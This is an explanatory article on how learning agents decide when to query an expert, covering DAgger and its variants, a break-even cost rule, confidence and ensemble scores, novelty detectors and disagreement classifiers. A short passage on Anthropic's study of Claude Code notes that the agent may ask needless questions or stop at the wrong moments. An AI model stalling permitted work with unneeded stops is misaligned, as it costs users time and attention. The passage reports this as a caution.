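# Learning When an Agent Should Ask an Expert for Help

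## The decision to ask and what it costs

An agent is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as steering a car, moving a robot arm, labeling a text or editing a program. Many agents can call on an expert, which may be a person, a hand-written program or a stronger model. The expert can supply the right action, give advice or take control for a while. Each request, called a query, uses resources such as a driver's attention, an engineer's time or the money to run a larger model. Asking at every step uses at least as much as having the expert work alone, but an agent that never asks makes mistakes the expert could have prevented. The rule that decides at each step whether to ask is called the query policy, though some authors call it a gate.

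A query policy decides whether to ask the expert based on a signal, often by comparing it with a threshold. The signal may be the agent's own confidence, the disagreement among several separately trained copies of the agent, or the output of a second model that predicts the agent's errors, as in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016). The agent can act on the expert's answer at once, store it as a training example, or do both, and how useful the query is depends heavily on this choice.

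### Rescue now or a label for later

An agent can ask an expert for help to avoid a mistake or to get a training label. For example, a steering model may have low confidence in its prediction at a bend. If a human driver takes the wheel, the car stays on the road. If the driver only records the right steering angle while the car follows the model's choice, the car may leave the road, but the next version of the model can learn from the recorded angle.

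Some systems have only one of these reasons to ask. *SynAct* (2026) describes language-model agents whose expert is available only during training, so they cannot ask for help once in use. The method uses a fixed query budget on the decision points that look most consequential, and the expert writes a reusable rule based on them. By contrast, a deployed agent whose parameters no longer change cannot learn from a label, so it should ask only when the answer helps with the current task.

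The moments when a robot needs a label for training can differ from those when it needs a rescue. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) observes that a robot's action can differ widely from its supervisor's without harm while the gripper moves through free space. If that region is new to the robot, a label there adds missing training data, but a rescue would achieve nothing. A robot placing an object on a crowded shelf may have seen the situation many times and still fail through a small error, so help is valuable there. The two needs can overlap, though, since Hoque and colleagues also think such bottlenecks need extra supervision before the robot learns them reliably.

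### Why small errors compound

Much of the work on asking for help grew out of imitation learning, in which an agent learns a task by copying an expert, without receiving an explicit reward. In the simplest version, behavior cloning, an ordinary supervised learning algorithm uses recordings of the expert performing the task to train a model that predicts the expert's action in each state.

The agent's actions determine what it sees next, so one mistake can lead to more. A good driver rarely comes near the edge of the road, so recordings of good driving contain few examples of recovering from it. A slightly imperfect agent drifts towards the edge, meets views that are missing from its training data, and steers worse there than it did in the middle of the lane. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the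 standard bound. If the agent errs with probability ε per step on the expert's states, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over a task of T steps. This is because there are T chances to make a first mistake, each with probability about ε, and the agent may then err on every remaining step, of which there are up to T. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, independent errors would average 0.1 per run, but compounding can raise that to 10.

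More demonstrations of the same kind do not necessarily help. Ross and colleagues trained a controller to steer a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track with no barriers. Extra laps by the human expert brought no improvement, because they were nearly identical and included no examples of recovering from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the agent trained to copy the expert often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped from a distance and the data had no examples of what to do up close.

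### DAgger, step by step

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. In its simplest form it runs as follows.

1. The expert performs the task, and a first agent trains on the recorded states and actions.
2. The current agent performs the task itself, mistakes included.
3. The expert states what it would have done in every state the agent visited.
4. The algorithm adds these new pairs to all the earlier ones and trains the next agent on the whole collection.
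5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds, the algorithm keeps the agent that does best on validation data.

A common variant of step 2 picks at random between the expert's action and the agent's at each moment, and the probability of picking the expert's falls from round to round.

DAgger queries the expert at every state it samples, without deciding whether each query is needed. It tries to minimize the agent's average error over the states the agent itself reaches. Those states can't be listed in advance, so the algorithm has to run the agent to sample them. It can measure the error at each sampled state only by comparing the agent's action with the expert's. To skip some states, it would need another way to tell that the agent was right there, and plain DAgger has none.

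In the kart game, the agent stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. The expert labelled about 1,000 images per lap, or about 15,000 in total. The Mario experiments used 20 rounds of 5,000 data points each, and a planning program with access to the game's internal state provided all 100,000 labels. Zhang and Cho point out that asking a human expert to label every collected state is exhausting as well as expensive.

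DAgger's theoretical guarantee is that the extra cost grows at most in proportion to uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost does not grow quadratically with T. But if one wrong action ruins the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than the one for behavior cloning.

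The advantage of querying an expert over learning from demonstrations alone is less certain than the T²ε bound suggests. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the number of demonstrations behavior cloning needs grows only linearly with task length if it uses a logarithmic loss, the expert is deterministic, the model class contains the expert's policy, and every step uses the same parameters. Under these conditions, interaction has no general advantage when measured in whole demonstrations. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) instead counts individual labelled states. Its method labels one state per round, drawn from the agent's latest run, and has a better guarantee than behavior cloning if C is well below R/μ. Here C is the cost of an interactive label relative to a recorded one, R is the largest total reward, and μ is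 the most reward that one mistake can lose. If R is 1,000 and μ is at most 10, interactive labels can cost many times more than recorded ones and still be worthwhile. On several simulated control tasks, the method matched or beat behavior cloning with half as many labels.

Imitation learning is harder for robots, whose actions are often continuous. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that with continuous actions a smooth, deterministic imitator can make errors that grow exponentially with task length, even in a system that damps disturbances by itself. Richer policies, such as ones that commit to several actions at a time, can reduce this growth, but in unstable systems no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid it. So the case for querying an expert during training seems strongest in physical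 control and where mistakes are easy to recover from, and weaker for tasks with discrete actions and plentiful demonstrations.

Even correct answers from the expert can be of limited use, because the agent may be unable to reproduce them from its own observations. An expert in a simulator often sees things the agent cannot, such as exact velocities. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, found that copying such an expert became less competitive with ordinary reinforcement learning as they added random noise to a simulated robot's motors.

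### Who decides that help is needed

DAgger asks people to label actions without giving them full control of the agent, and people do this badly. Drivers steer by feeling how the car responds. If the wheel has no effect, or works only some of the time, they overcorrect or adapt to the lag. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) therefore lets the human decide when to take over. The person watches the agent drive, takes the wheel when the situation looks unsafe, steers the car back to safety and returns control with a button. Only the person's actions during these takeovers are added to the training data. In a simulated task of weaving between parked cars, agents trained this way left the road and collided less often than agents trained with DAgger on the same number of labels. DAgger's results also became unstable in later rounds, which Kelly and colleagues tentatively attribute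 to worse labels.

In human-gated help, the person decides when to step in, and the agent need not know that anything is wrong. The person must watch constantly, and the method fails when they cannot spot danger and react in time. In agent-gated help, which roboticists call robot-gated, the agent asks for help and the person is free to do something else until then. One supervisor can look after several robots, but a problem the agent fails to notice goes unreported. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) found in a driving simulator that an agent's uncertainty often did not coincide with the moments when a human expert intervened.

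Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). This difference is to be expected, because an agent can list the options it is considering but can hardly ask about a fact it doesn't know is missing. Claude classified the reasons, and Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments.

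The number of queries understates the burden they place on a person. Hoque and colleagues define a supervisor's burden as the number of switches to human control, multiplied by the sum of the delay per switch and the number of actions the person then takes. Four interventions of 15 actions each, with a delay of 10 time steps per switch, come to 4 × (10 + 15) = 100 time steps, of which 40 are switching delay. Reducing this burden is not always an improvement. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that withholding help a robot needs can undermine both safety and the task.

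### The break-even rule

The simplest way to weigh help against its cost treats each decision on its own. Suppose the agent's next action is wrong with probability p, the expert's answer is wrong with probability q, any error costs a loss L, and a query costs c in the same units. Acting alone has an expected cost of pL. Asking and following the answer costs c + qL. Asking is cheaper when pL > c + qL, which rearranges to

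(p − q) × L > c.

The agent should ask when its error probability exceeds q + c/L. With a loss of L = 20 per error, a query cost of c = 1 and an expert error rate of q = 2%, the threshold is 0.02 + 1/20, or 7%. If the agent's error probability is 10%, the expected loss is 2.0 from acting alone and 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 from asking, so it should ask. At 5%, the expected loss from acting alone falls to 1.0 while asking stays at 1.4, so it should act alone.

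Whether the agent should ask depends on the gap between its error rate and the expert's. On a case so hard that the agent errs 40% of the time and the expert 38%, the query saves 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 and costs 1, so the agent should not ask, even though it is very uncertain. The same gap matters in cascades, where a small model can pass an input to a larger one. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) uses the difference between the two models' probabilities of being right to derive the best rule for passing inputs on.

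Every quantity in the rule is hard to specify for a real agent. The loss L is rarely constant. Steering the wrong way on an empty road may do almost no harm, while the same error beside a truck may cause a crash. In a sequence of actions, L must also include everything that follows from the mistake, and an agent pushed into unfamiliar states is more likely to err again. The query cost c is hard to express in units of task reward, which is one reason some methods train the agent with a penalty for each query.

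The rule also ignores the value of a label for future decisions. In the example, a query at 5% agent error saves 0.6 and costs 1, a shortfall of 0.4. Suppose similar states will come up 50 more times and the label would lower the agent's error on them by one percentage point. That would save a further 50 × 0.01 × 20 = 10, far more than the shortfall. During training, it can therefore make sense to ask even when the agent's error is well below 7%. The threshold should rise towards 7% as the agent has less left to learn.

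The probabilities p and q are the hardest part of the decision because the agent does not know them. An agent that estimates its error rate at 5% when it is actually 10% will not ask, and will lose 0.6 on average each time. It will not learn of the mistake unless the environment reveals it or someone steps in.

### Expected Myopic Gain

*Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain*, an early proposal by Cohn, Maxim and colleagues, addresses several of these gaps at once. It gives the agent a probability distribution over possible versions of its world, each with its own rewards and its own chances that an action leads to a given state. The agent follows the plan with the highest expected long-term value under that distribution. An answer from the human operator changes the distribution and may change the plan. The gain from the answer is the new plan's value minus the old plan's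 value, both calculated under the updated distribution.

The gain from an answer is never negative when the old and new plans are both judged by the agent's new beliefs. If an agent expects 10 from route A and 8 from route B, and the operator reports a fault that cuts A's value to 5, the agent switches to B and expects 8. Without the answer it would have taken A and received 5, so the gain is 3. Comparing the 8 with the 10 it expected before the answer would instead show a loss of 2.

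Since the agent doesn't know what the answer will be, it averages the gain over all possible answers, weighting each by its current probability. If the bad news about A has a 20% chance and a gain of 3, and every other answer leaves A the better route, the expected gain is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. The agent picks the question with the largest expected gain minus cost, and asks it only if the difference is positive. A query that cannot change the plan has a gain of zero, however unsure the agent is. Cohn and colleagues give the example of an agent that will reach the same state whatever it does now. Even if it has no idea what to do in that state, asking how to act in the present one would be a waste.

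The method is optimal if the agent can ask exactly one question, now, and never revises its plan after the answer. "Myopic" refers to this restriction. The calculation includes rewards far into the future but leaves out anything the agent might learn later. It also assumes that every answer is correct, so it doesn't account for the expert's error rate.

Cohn and colleagues tested what happens when these conditions fail, using two toy worlds with an operator who was always right. In the smaller one, a tree with two moves, the question the method chose was worth 0.0202 on average, close to the method's estimate of 0.0212, while a random question was worth 0.0137. When the agent then received two more facts without asking, the question's added value fell to 0.0121. At a query cost of 0.015, the agent would have asked and ended up worse off.

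The timing of a question also affected its value. In a nine-state grid, Cohn and colleagues found that a question about where an action leads was worth 0.715 if the agent had to ask before moving, and 0.869 if it could wait until an answer could change its next action. By then, the agent knew which hazard it was near. Questions about rewards were worth 1.23 in both cases, because knowing where the rewards are already helps the agent choose its first step.

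## Fixed rules and confidence thresholds

The simplest query policies don't need examples of when asking is worthwhile. Some follow a fixed rule regardless of the agent's situation, and others compare a confidence or familiarity score to a threshold.

### Rules that ignore the agent's confidence

An agent can always ask, never ask, or ask at random with probability p at each step. Over a task of T steps, the random rule makes pT queries on average, so a 200-step task with p = 0.1 takes about 20 queries. These rules mostly serve as baselines. If a scoring method does no better than the random rule with the same number of queries, it has not identified when help matters. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* that a random rule with a well-chosen p outperformed more sophisticated methods in several environments.

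Another option is to use the whole query budget on the first n states the agent meets, a rule that Nuttall (2022) calls early advising in *Uncertainty Methods in Active Reinforcement Learning*. The agent needs help nearly everywhere at first, so few queries are wasted, but none are left for difficult states that it reaches only once it has improved.

A schedule reduces help gradually. For the DAgger variant that picks at random between the expert's action and the agent's, *DropoutDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2017) started with the expert in full control and multiplied its probability of acting by 0.63 each round. That probability was 63% after one round, 40% after two and 1% after ten. The schedule does not depend on what the agent is about to do, so a late-round agent will almost always carry out its own action, however dangerous.

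Importance advising does look at the state, but from the expert's side. It applies when the expert has a function Q(s, a) that estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s. The importance of the state is

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

where the maximum and minimum are over all actions. The expert gives advice when this gap is large, which roughly corresponds to a large loss L in the break-even rule. Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out two drawbacks. The expert may keep giving advice on states the agent has already mastered, and it has to watch the agent at every step.

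### Confidence scores from one action distribution

Many agents output one number for each possible action, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b)),

where the sum runs over all actions b. Suppose a steering model gives the logits 2, 1 and 0 to left, straight and right. The probabilities are then 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Danesh and colleagues tested five ways to turn such an output into a single confidence score. In each case a higher score means more confidence, and the agent asks when the score falls below a threshold.

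| Score | Formula | Logits 2, 1, 0 | Logits 5, 4, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest logit | max z(a) | 2 | 5 |
| Highest probability | max p(a) | 0.665 | 0.665 |
| Margin | highest p minus second-highest p | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Negative entropy | Σ p(a) ln p(a) | −0.83 | −0.83 |
| Negative energy | ln Σ exp(z(a)) | 2.41 | 5.41 |

Entropy is 0 when one action has all the probability, and reaches its maximum, ln 3 ≈ 1.10 for three actions, when all are equally likely. Energy is the negative of the log-sum-exp in the last row, so low energy means high confidence. In the last column, adding 3 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises the log-sum-exp by 3. Energy therefore depends on the overall size of the logits, unlike the scores based on probabilities. This can help if unfamiliar inputs produce weak logits for every action.

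The scores can also rank the same two states in opposite orders. For example, an agent might give its three actions probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 in one state and 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 in another. The highest probability is the same in both. The agent is less confident in the first state when measured by margin (0.01 against 0.25), but less confident in the second when measured by entropy (1.04 against 0.74). The rankings differ because the margin compares only the two most likely actions, while entropy depends on the probabilities of all three.

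### Setting the threshold from trial runs

If the highest probability were the agent's true chance of being right, designers could use the break-even rule to set the threshold. With the 7% error threshold from the earlier example, the agent would ask whenever its highest probability fell below 93%. But a network's probabilities are often too high or too low, and a margin or an energy isn't a probability of being right, so designers usually choose the threshold by trial.

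Danesh and colleagues ran an undertrained version of the agent 64 times on the training tasks and recorded its confidence scores. They took every tenth percentile of these scores, from 0 to 100, as a candidate threshold, ran the agent with each of the 11, and kept the one with the highest average reward after subtracting a penalty for queries. Percentiles allow the same search for every type of score, even though a margin lies between 0 and 1 and a log-sum-exp can take any value.

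For example, suppose trial runs give ten scores: 0.41, 0.52, 0.58, 0.66, 0.71, 0.83, 0.90, 0.94, 0.97 and 0.99. With a threshold of 0.55, near the 20th percentile, the agent would have asked in two of the ten states. The share can be quite different in use. If the agent moves to a place where most of its scores are below 0.55, it will ask most of the time. If it moves to a place where it is just as confident as in the trial runs but wrong more often, it will ask no more than before.

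### Ensemble variance and dropout

A single network's confidence can be very high even on an input unlike anything in its training data. Ensemble variance is meant to detect such inputs. The designer trains several copies of the agent, each with different random starting weights and usually a different random sample of the data. The copies learn nearly the same behavior where data is plentiful and tend to differ where it is scarce.

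Suppose three copies of a steering model output angles of 4, 5 and 6 degrees on a familiar road. The average is 5 and the variance is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.67. At an unfamiliar junction they output −10, 5 and 20 degrees. The average is still 5, so it doesn't show the change, but the variance rises to (225 + 0 + 225)/3 = 150.

Dropout gives a similar measure from one network. During each pass, the network switches off a random fraction of its units. If the designer leaves this on after training and runs the same input many times, the outputs vary, and their spread serves as the uncertainty estimate. This avoids training several networks but requires many passes for each decision. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) fitted an ensemble and a dropout network to eight points on a wavy curve and compared them with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty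 grows with distance from the data. By eye, the ensemble's uncertainty looked more like that of the Gaussian process. Each of the ensemble's ten networks needed 300 training passes through the data, against 2,400 for the dropout network.

Agents that learn from reward can apply the same idea to their value estimates. Da Silva and colleagues gave one network several output layers, called heads, each with its own estimate of Q(s, a). They measured uncertainty as the variance across heads, averaged over the actions. The agent asks for advice when this uncertainty is above a fixed threshold and it has advice budget left. As the agent learns, the heads' estimates converge and it stops asking.

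In a small grid world with holes to avoid, this agent did as well as one with importance advising but used less advice. It stopped asking well before its budget ran out, while the agents with random and importance advising used their whole budgets. In the video game Pong, it scored higher than both. The Pong result is weaker evidence because it comes from 20 runs, compared with 200 in the grid world, and the plots show only 60% confidence intervals.

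Nuttall later found that the choice of uncertainty method greatly affects when the agent asks. The comparison covered ensembles, dropout and variance networks, which learn to predict how noisy their own value estimates are. Each agent could make up to 2,000 queries. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, all three methods used a threshold of 0.3. By episode 30, the dropout agent had used all 2,000 queries, the variance network had made about 260, and the ensemble had made about one. Dropout's uncertainty estimate kept rising after the agent had learned the task. Thresholds ranged from 0.05 for swinging up a two-link pendulum to 16 for landing a spacecraft.

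Nuttall addressed this by comparing the agent's current uncertainty with recent values instead of a fixed number. The agent asks for help when its uncertainty is higher than at, say, 75% of its recent steps. That percentage rises by 5 points when the latest episode's reward is above the recent average, and falls by 5 points otherwise. Results were broadly similar to those with hand-tuned thresholds, though they varied a lot on the spacecraft task. In Cartpole, the dropout agent needed a third fewer queries.

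Nuttall also checked whether the uncertainty estimates were calibrated, meaning that a 90% interval contains the true value 90% of the time. None of the three methods was well calibrated on the agents' value estimates, and most errors were towards overconfidence. A poorly calibrated score can still rank states usefully, but the break-even rule can't use it directly as a probability of error.

### Why a small action difference does not make a state safe

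When the expert's action is available at every training step, an obvious rule is to let the agent act if its action is close enough to the expert's. Menda and colleagues argue in *EnsembleDAgger* that no single limit on the difference works everywhere. A limit strict enough to prevent a crash beside a wall would needlessly take control away from the agent in the middle of an empty room.

The ideal limit would depend on the distance to danger, which the agent usually doesn't know. EnsembleDAgger uses familiarity in its place. Careful experts keep away from danger, so states unlike those in the training data are more likely to be dangerous. The agent may act only if both of these conditions hold:

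1. The squared difference between the ensemble's average action and the expert's action is at most τ.
2. The variance of the ensemble's actions is at most χ.

Otherwise the expert acts. Menda and colleagues call the first condition the discrepancy rule and the second the doubt rule.

An experiment compared the two rules on a simulated pendulum that the agent had to balance upright, with thresholds set so that each rule let the agent act in the same share of all possible states. Under the doubt rule, these states clustered around the ones the expert had already labeled. Under the discrepancy rule, they were scattered, and many were dangerous. In those states the agent's output matched the expert's by chance, and a small disturbance could take the agent to a state where the two differed.

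A second experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The doubt rule produced a better agent than the discrepancy rule when both led to the same loss of performance while the expert and agent shared control. Using both rules was safer than using either alone, but it improved the trained agent only slightly, and only at some settings.

The full rule does not save queries, because the expert must supply an action for the comparison when the variance is low and must act when it is high. Only the doubt rule can run without the expert. Menda and colleagues also assume that the expert mostly has one preferred action in each state. If the expert sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, averaging the two actions may steer the agent into it.

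DropoutDAgger, an earlier method by Menda and colleagues, combines closeness and certainty in one test. The agent runs its network N times with dropout and finds the share of proposed actions that are within a distance τ of the expert's. It acts only if that share is at least p. With p = 0.6, for example, an agent whose average action matches the expert's exactly is still not allowed to act if only half of its samples are close. On HalfCheetah, Menda and colleagues found that DropoutDAgger was the only DAgger variant they tested that did not reduce the joint performance of agent and expert during training, and the agent learned about as fast as with the others. This held even when they added noise to the agent's observations.

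### Novelty and risk in ThriftyDAgger

EnsembleDAgger treats familiar states as safe, and Menda and colleagues acknowledge that this fails at bottlenecks, where even the expert has to pass close to danger. ThriftyDAgger adds a second score for such places. Its novelty score is the ensemble variance, averaged over the components of the action. Its risk score is

Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a),

where Q estimates the discounted probability that the robot will reach its goal if it takes action a in state s and then continues on its own. A network learns Q from recorded steps. The target is 1 if the robot is at the goal, and otherwise γ times the estimate for the next step, where γ is slightly less than 1.

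Because of the discount, risk depends on how long the robot takes to succeed as well as on its probability of failure. With γ = 0.99, a robot that is certain to succeed in 50 steps has Q = 0.99^50 ≈ 0.61 and a risk of 0.39. Hoque and colleagues need the score only to separate risky states from others.

The robot asks for help if either score is above its threshold. The supervisor chooses a target rate α, the share of time steps at which the robot should ask. Each threshold is the (1 − α) quantile of that score over the states the robot has visited so far. With α = 0.01, the robot asks when its novelty or its risk is in the top 1% of past values. Since either score can trigger a request, the total request rate can reach nearly twice the target. In a simulated task of threading a ring over a cylinder, novelty triggered requests at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%, or 1.94% in all.

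After training with ThriftyDAgger on this task, the robot succeeded on its own in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger, where the human decides when to step in. Without either the novelty score or the risk score, it succeeded in only 49. However, ThriftyDAgger's supervisor took about twice as many actions per training episode as HG-DAgger's (43.6 against 20.3), so some of the advantage may come from extra training data.

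Hoque and colleagues also tested the method with ten people, who each supervised three simulated robots. When no robot needed help, they played a card-matching game, which stood in for other work. The comparison included Zhang and Cho's SafeDAgger, which asks for help when it predicts that the robot's action differs greatly from the supervisor's. It also included LazyDAgger, a version of SafeDAgger with longer interventions. With HG-DAgger, participants had to watch the robots all the time and could not play.

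| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Robot successes | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | none (no game) |

With ThriftyDAgger, the robots had 80% more successes and participants found 58% more pairs than with LazyDAgger. Participants also reported less frustration with these two methods than with SafeDAgger, which interrupted them more than twice as often. The study was small and used a single task, but it measured how queries affected a person's other work.

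### Variance of the return

An agent can also ask for help when it is uncertain how the task will turn out. In *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Singi, He and colleagues, 2023), the agent asks when the variance of its return, R, is at or above a threshold. The return is the total discounted reward from the current state onwards, so a high variance means that the agent, acting alone, might do very well or very badly.

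The agent can learn this variance during ordinary training, without an expert. Standard Q-learning already estimates the average return, Q. The agent also learns M, the average of the squared return, and the variance is M − Q². If r is the immediate reward and R′ the return from the next state, then R = r + γR′, and squaring gives

R² = r² + 2γrR′ + γ²R′².

The learning target for M therefore combines r² with the next state's estimates of Q and M. The formula printed in the paper leaves out the r in the middle term.

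Singi and colleagues tested the method on slippery grids, where the agent's chosen move worked as intended 45% of the time and was otherwise random. The expert's moves never slipped. They compared the method with agents that were penalized during training for each call to the expert. On a grid with traps, the two approaches did equally well for the same number of calls. But each penalty-trained agent had made about 70,000 calls during training, while the variance-based agent had made none.

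On a grid with a risky shortcut, the penalty-trained agent did better than the variance-based agent. It had learned that it could get help on the shortcut, so it went that way. The variance-based agent had learned to act without help, and took the longer route. Any threshold added after training has this limitation, because the agent may ask for help where it ends up but doesn't plan its route around the help available.

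Return variance also misses states in which the agent is almost certain to fail. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0. The variance is 0.25 when the chance of success is 50%, and 0.0475 when it is either 95% or 5%. At 95%, the agent reasonably carries on alone. At 5%, it doesn't ask either, although an expert might rescue the task. ThriftyDAgger's risk score would be at least 0.95 in that state.

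### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

An agent can also decide when to ask by testing whether its input resembles the training data. Deep SVDD (support vector data description) trains a separate network to map familiar inputs to points close to a fixed center. A new input's distance from the center is its anomaly score, and the agent asks for help if the score exceeds a threshold. Danesh and colleagues trained such detectors on observations from 64 runs. They tried raw observations, the agent's internal features, its action probabilities and combinations of these as inputs. They chose the threshold by trial, as with the confidence scores, but spaced the candidates evenly between the lowest and highest anomaly scores.

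A common alternative is to fix the rate of false alarms. *A Uniform Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes a detector for image classifiers that uses an earlier form of SVDD, with thresholds set so that 95% of familiar samples pass. An agent with the same setting would ask for help at about 5% of familiar steps, or about ten times in a 200-step task where nothing is unusual. The older SVDD performs poorly on inputs with many dimensions, so the detector first averages each channel of the network's image features.

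An agent does not always need help with an unfamiliar input. A robot that has learned to pick up red blocks may handle blue ones well, but a detector that looks for unfamiliar inputs in raw images could still make it ask for help with each one.

### Asking a language model

*When to ASK* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the expert. The agent is trained by reinforcement learning on FrozenLake, a game in which it receives a reward of 1 for crossing a grid of ice to a goal without falling into holes. At each step, the agent runs its network 100 times with dropout to estimate its uncertainty. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the agent sends the language model its proposed move and a description of the nearby squares, then follows the model's answer.

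The uncertainty score is the sum of two parts. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data, and the method measures it by how far the individual runs differ from their average. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the situation, and the method measures it by the average entropy of the runs. Suppose there are two possible moves. If half the runs are certain of one and half of the other, the epistemic part is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and the aleatoric part is 0. If every run gives each move 50%, the two values are reversed. The total is 0.69 in both cases, because the sum always equals the entropy of the average distribution. A threshold on the total therefore can't distinguish an agent that lacks experience from one facing two equally good moves.

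On new maps the same size as the training maps, the language models brought almost no improvement. The agent alone averaged a reward of 0.93 on 6×6 maps and 0.79 on 8×8 maps, and most combinations matched this. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the reward on 8×8 maps fell to 0.71 because the model sometimes replaced good moves with worse ones.

The results were very different when an agent trained on 8×8 maps played on smaller ones. It almost never reached the goal alone. With help from a 32-billion-parameter model, its reward rose to 0.95 on 4×4 maps and 0.58 on 7×7 maps. With a 72-billion-parameter model, the reward was still 0.95 on 4×4 maps but rose to 0.68 on 7×7 maps. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters barely helped. All the models tested are from the 2024 Qwen2.5 family, so the size needed today may be quite different.

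Monteiro and colleagues attribute the gains to combining the agent with the language model and using uncertainty to decide when to ask. But in all the tests on smaller maps, the agent asked at every step, so the gains are evidence for always asking a capable model. They don't show whether the threshold can trigger requests at the right moments. It's also unclear how much the agent's own suggestions contributed. The language models did badly when they played alone, but those tests used maps of the original sizes.

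### Confident mistakes and harmless doubt

None of these scores reliably detects when an agent is confident but wrong. Copies trained on the same data can share a mistake. Suppose a car has learned only from drives on dry roads, and black ice looks like wet asphalt to its camera. All the copies may propose the same speed, so the ensemble variance will be low, and a detector of unfamiliar images may find nothing unusual. More copies would not help, because the data contains nothing that would make them disagree. The result is false agreement, in which the agent proceeds as if the expert would approve and, because it makes no query, does not find out that the expert would object.

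The opposite error is to ask when the answer makes no difference. On an open grid, moving right and then down may be as good as moving down and then right. An agent that gives each first move a probability of 50% has a margin of 0 and high entropy, yet neither move is a mistake. Monteiro and colleagues suggest that a language model's general knowledge can help break such ties, but breaking a tie gains nothing if both moves lead to the same reward.

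Most of the scores also leave out the consequences of an error, and none measures how good the expert is, although the break-even rule requires both. The agent's internal signals may also contain too little information to estimate its error rate. When Danesh and colleagues trained query policies with full access to the expert and the test tasks, policies given the raw observations usually did better than those given only the agent's internal signals. The researchers suggest that an agent trained only to act alone doesn't develop internal signals that readily show when it needs help.

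## Classifiers that predict disagreement between agent and expert

A disagreement classifier learns from cases in which the expert would have acted differently from the agent, unlike scores for confidence, variance and novelty, which describe the agent and its training data. To train one, a designer compares the agent's and expert's actions in a set of states and labels each state by whether they differ. The classifier learns to predict that label without seeing the expert's action. In use, it runs at every step, and the agent asks for help only when the classifier predicts a difference.

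Zhang and Cho introduced this approach with SafeDAgger, a version of DAgger that labels only some of the states the agent visits. They call the classifier a safety policy.

### From steering angles to labels

SafeDAgger's agent is a neural network that drives a simulated car using images from a front-facing camera. It outputs a steering value between −1 and 1 and decides whether to brake. If π(s) is the agent's steering in state s and π*(s) is the expert's, the deviation is

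ε(s) = (π(s) − π*(s))².

The brake does not count. For actions with several components, the deviation is the sum of the squared differences. A threshold τ turns it into a label:

y(s) = 1 ("safe") if ε(s) ≤ τ, and y(s) = 0 ("unsafe") if ε(s) > τ.

Zhang and Cho set τ to 0.0025, which allows a steering difference of up to 0.05, or 2.5% of the range from full left to full right. If the agent steers 0.10 and the expert 0.13, the deviation is 0.0009 and the state is safe. If the expert steers 0.18, the deviation is 0.0064 and the state is unsafe.

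The classifier outputs a probability g(s) that the state is safe. Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all labeled states:

−[y(s) ln g(s) + (1 − y(s)) ln(1 − g(s))].

A prediction of 0.9 costs 0.11 if the state is safe and 2.30 if it is unsafe, so confident mistakes are expensive.

### How SafeDAgger trains both models

The algorithm runs as follows.

1. The expert drives while the algorithm records two separate sets of states and expert actions. The first agent trains on one of them.
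2. The algorithm compares this agent's actions with the expert's in both sets, and the classifier trains on the resulting labels.
3. The agent drives. The expert takes over whenever the classifier predicts that a state is unsafe.
4. The algorithm keeps only the states that the classifier marked unsafe, and adds them to the agent's training data with the expert's actions.
5. The agent retrains on the larger set. The algorithm then recomputes the labels with the new agent, and the classifier retrains too.
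6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat for a set number of rounds.

Step 1 uses a separate set because the agent has already learned to match the expert on its own training data, so training the classifier only on those states would give it unusually few examples of disagreement. Step 3 keeps the car on the road, so each drive yields more data before a crash ends it. Step 4 needs fewer queries than DAgger.

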